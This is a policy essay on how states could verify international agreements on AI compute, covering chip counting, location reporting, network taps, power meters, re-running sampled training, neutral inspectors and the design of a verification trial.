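Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement can yet show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to treaties on how models behave. It matters less for treaties on how much computing a state does, because chips are physical objects and inspectors can repeat a computation to check it.

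*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors count the chips in every declared data centre and use cameras to check that none leave. This would show where the declared chips are but not what they are used for, and it would also reveal the layout of each building to inspectors. To detect undeclared chips, governments would compare the count with the output of the few factories that make them. If the factories had shipped a million chips and inspectors found 950,000, the missing 50,000 would be a greater concern than anything in the declared buildings.

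Chips could also report their own locations, which would spare the host a visit. Servers in known places would send each chip a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The rival would learn only roughly where the chip is. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could use a computer somewhere else to reply in the chip's place.

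### Sensors on networks and power

Some checks would limit what chips can do together without examining their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Chips training a large model together have to exchange updates that can be as big as the model itself. If an update were two terabytes, a connection carrying one megabyte a second would take about 23 days to send it. The same connection could carry roughly 200,000 words of text a second, enough for the chips to answer users' questions.

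Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so this method exposes relatively little. Its weakness is that developers are learning to train models over slow connections. As developers get better at this, inspectors may also have to check many smaller data centres, which would expose more sites.

Other devices would record what the chips do. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with the work the developer declared. A tap could provide strong evidence, but the data may include the model's weights, so a faulty or rigged tap could expose the developer's most valuable secret. Power meters are much safer because they mainly show how hard the chips are working. They are also easier to evade, since a state could try to make banned training draw power in the same pattern as permitted work.

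Inspectors could combine these records to check whether a data centre had enough unexplained computing time for a banned run. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days, and inspectors can account for 95% of them. The remaining 360,000 are too few for a banned run that needs two million. But six such data centres would have 2.16 million unexplained chip-hours between them, enough for a banned run if they could work together.

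### Re-running a sample of the work

A developer could prove what it did with its chips by letting a trusted computer repeat part of the work. During training, the developer would regularly save a snapshot of the model and give the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to it, which is a short string calculated from the snapshot. The string does not reveal the snapshot, but if the developer later changed the snapshot, the string would no longer match it. The inspectors would then pick some intervals between snapshots at random. For each interval, the trusted computer would start from the first snapshot, repeat the declared training and check that it arrived at the next.

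Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has lied about 50 of them. If inspectors re-run 60, which takes 6% of the original computing, they have a 96% chance of picking at least one false interval. If the developer lied about only one, the chance is 6%. Sampling is therefore better at finding a large hidden training run than a small one.

Inspectors may pick a false interval and still fail to recognise it. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still need tests for code and data that a developer has designed to fool the re-run. Chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat the same work, and a developer could cheat within the margin that inspectors allow for these differences.

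The trusted computer would have to be somewhere both sides considered safe. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The developer would submit encrypted files, the inspecting state could add its own secret tests, and only the results would come out. Harack and colleagues say that a perfect version would eliminate the transparency–security trade-off, but they do not expect any real system to be perfect.

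They suggest two ways to build it. One uses security features, already in some advanced AI chips, that hide data from a computer's owner while the chip works on it. The other uses new network equipment to make commitments to all the data passing through it.

The version that relies on AI chips makes the double trust problem especially hard to solve. China would have to trust a chip that an American company designed, or the United States would have to trust one from Huawei. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Network equipment can use older and simpler chips, which rivals might be able to inspect or make together.

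Both versions would differ from the warhead test, in which no instrument ever records the warhead's design. A computer that repeats a training run has to hold the model and its training data while it works, so it is an elaborate information barrier. It would also bring several rivals' secrets into one building, where a break-in could be worse than a theft from any single developer. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle confirm any computation, as Marleau and colleagues note, but they need a lot of extra computing, which would be a serious obstacle for training runs that already occupy thousands of chips for months.

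### How soon these methods could be ready

| Method | What it can prove | What it still reveals | What exists | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inspectors count chips | declared chips are on site | chip numbers, building layouts | cameras and ordinary inspection methods | now |
| chips report their location | a chip is roughly where the state says | approximate locations | designs; chips need better protection against tampering | several years for enough new chips |
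| slow connections between groups | the groups are not training a large model together | how the chips are connected | most of the technology | no date, but only minor changes needed |
| network taps | the chips did only the declared work | timing and volume of work; possibly the weights if the tap leaks | suitable taps still to be designed or identified | months for simple devices; under two years for one more secure design |
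| power meters | roughly how hard the chips worked | when the developer is busy | meters, but no proven way to identify the work | no date |
| re-running on trusted computers | the declared work produced the declared model | size and timing of runs; everything if the computers leak | some secure chips, but no jointly trusted data centre | a few years of serious effort |

The estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and from Harack and colleagues, who judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. Baker and colleagues give no overall date and say that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against people trying to defeat them.

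The shortest estimates leave out much of the work. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install simple devices outside the chips in as little as several months. But a network tap is useful only with software that can recognise a false declaration and a secure place to run it. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty, cost and timing of large-scale use are still uncertain. The five years would begin only when governments started serious work.

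*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is optimistic partly because inspectors with more access could often do without the missing technology. This may be technically true, but inspectors cannot use more access to make up for unfinished equipment if a state will not let a rival's engineers into its data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that interviews and protection for whistleblowers could begin sooner, but an engineer who answers questions about a training run may also reveal the training methods.

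### Neutral inspectors

States could instead send inspectors who do not work for the rival, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accusing state can send an observer, but the host controls what the observer sees. The inspectors' report must leave out anything unrelated to the treaty, and the host can ask them to remove confidential details from the draft. The treaty's organisation keeps the detailed findings.

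In the invented example used for the formal model, no deal was possible when s, the harm from greater transparency, was 1.2. If neutral inspectors let the rival learn only half of what they discover, s falls to 0.6, and a deal becomes possible with a detection rate between about 0.46 and 0.55.

The rival also has to believe the inspectors. If they detect half of all violations but the rival thinks the host would bribe or intimidate them into hiding one in five of their findings, the rival will count on a detection rate of only 0.4, which is too low for a deal. Neutral inspectors therefore also face the double trust problem, because the host must trust them to protect its secrets and the rival must trust them to report violations.

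The CIA's penetration of UNSCOM shows that having an international organisation run inspections does not guarantee confidentiality. Partial confidentiality is of little use for model weights, since a single leaked copy could be enough to break the deal. Neutral inspectors would be most useful for counting chips and examining buildings, and they should not be able to copy weights at all.

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. If the companies follow through, they will learn something about whether outsiders can work close to a developer's secrets and still report problems honestly.

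This would be only weak evidence about inspections between rival states. A company can choose evaluators it trusts, bind them by contract and sue them if they leak, but it could do little about an inspector who had taken its secrets home to a rival country. A company that volunteers for evaluation also has less reason to deceive its evaluators than a government hiding a banned project. Embedded evaluators could help developers work out which rooms, records and computers an outsider needs to see, but they cannot show that the United States could safely admit Chinese inspectors, or the reverse.

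### A trial that would show real progress

A convincing trial would measure both detection and leakage. Two governments could use a model whose weights are already public as a stand-in, as cobalt-60 was in Norway. The host would add invented secrets, such as a new training method and a private dataset. In some rounds it would also hide a banned training run. One team would inspect using only the agreed equipment.

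A second team would receive the equipment and everything the inspectors had learned, and try to reconstruct the secrets. A third would try to do the same using only satellite pictures and public information. If the second team did no better than the third, the inspection would have given a rival nothing useful. The host should also try to rig the equipment, and the inspectors should try to make it leak secrets.

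The trade-off would have eased if inspectors caught enough of the hidden runs to deter cheating and the second team gained little or nothing. The governments should agree on the pass marks beforehand, because each would otherwise be tempted to interpret a mixed result in its own favour.

Repetition could not prove that the weights were safe. Even if nothing leaked in twenty rounds, the chance of a leak could still be as high as 14%. The governments would need about 300 rounds without a leak to be fairly confident that the chance was below 1%, and even then an opponent might be saving its best attack for a real inspection. They would therefore also need equipment simple enough for experts on both sides to take apart and understand.

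The last step would be to use the same equipment on a model that one of the governments really wanted to protect. If that government had refused ordinary inspections but now accepted these, and its relations with the rival and its reasons for wanting a deal had not changed, that would be good evidence that it accepted because the inspections were safer.
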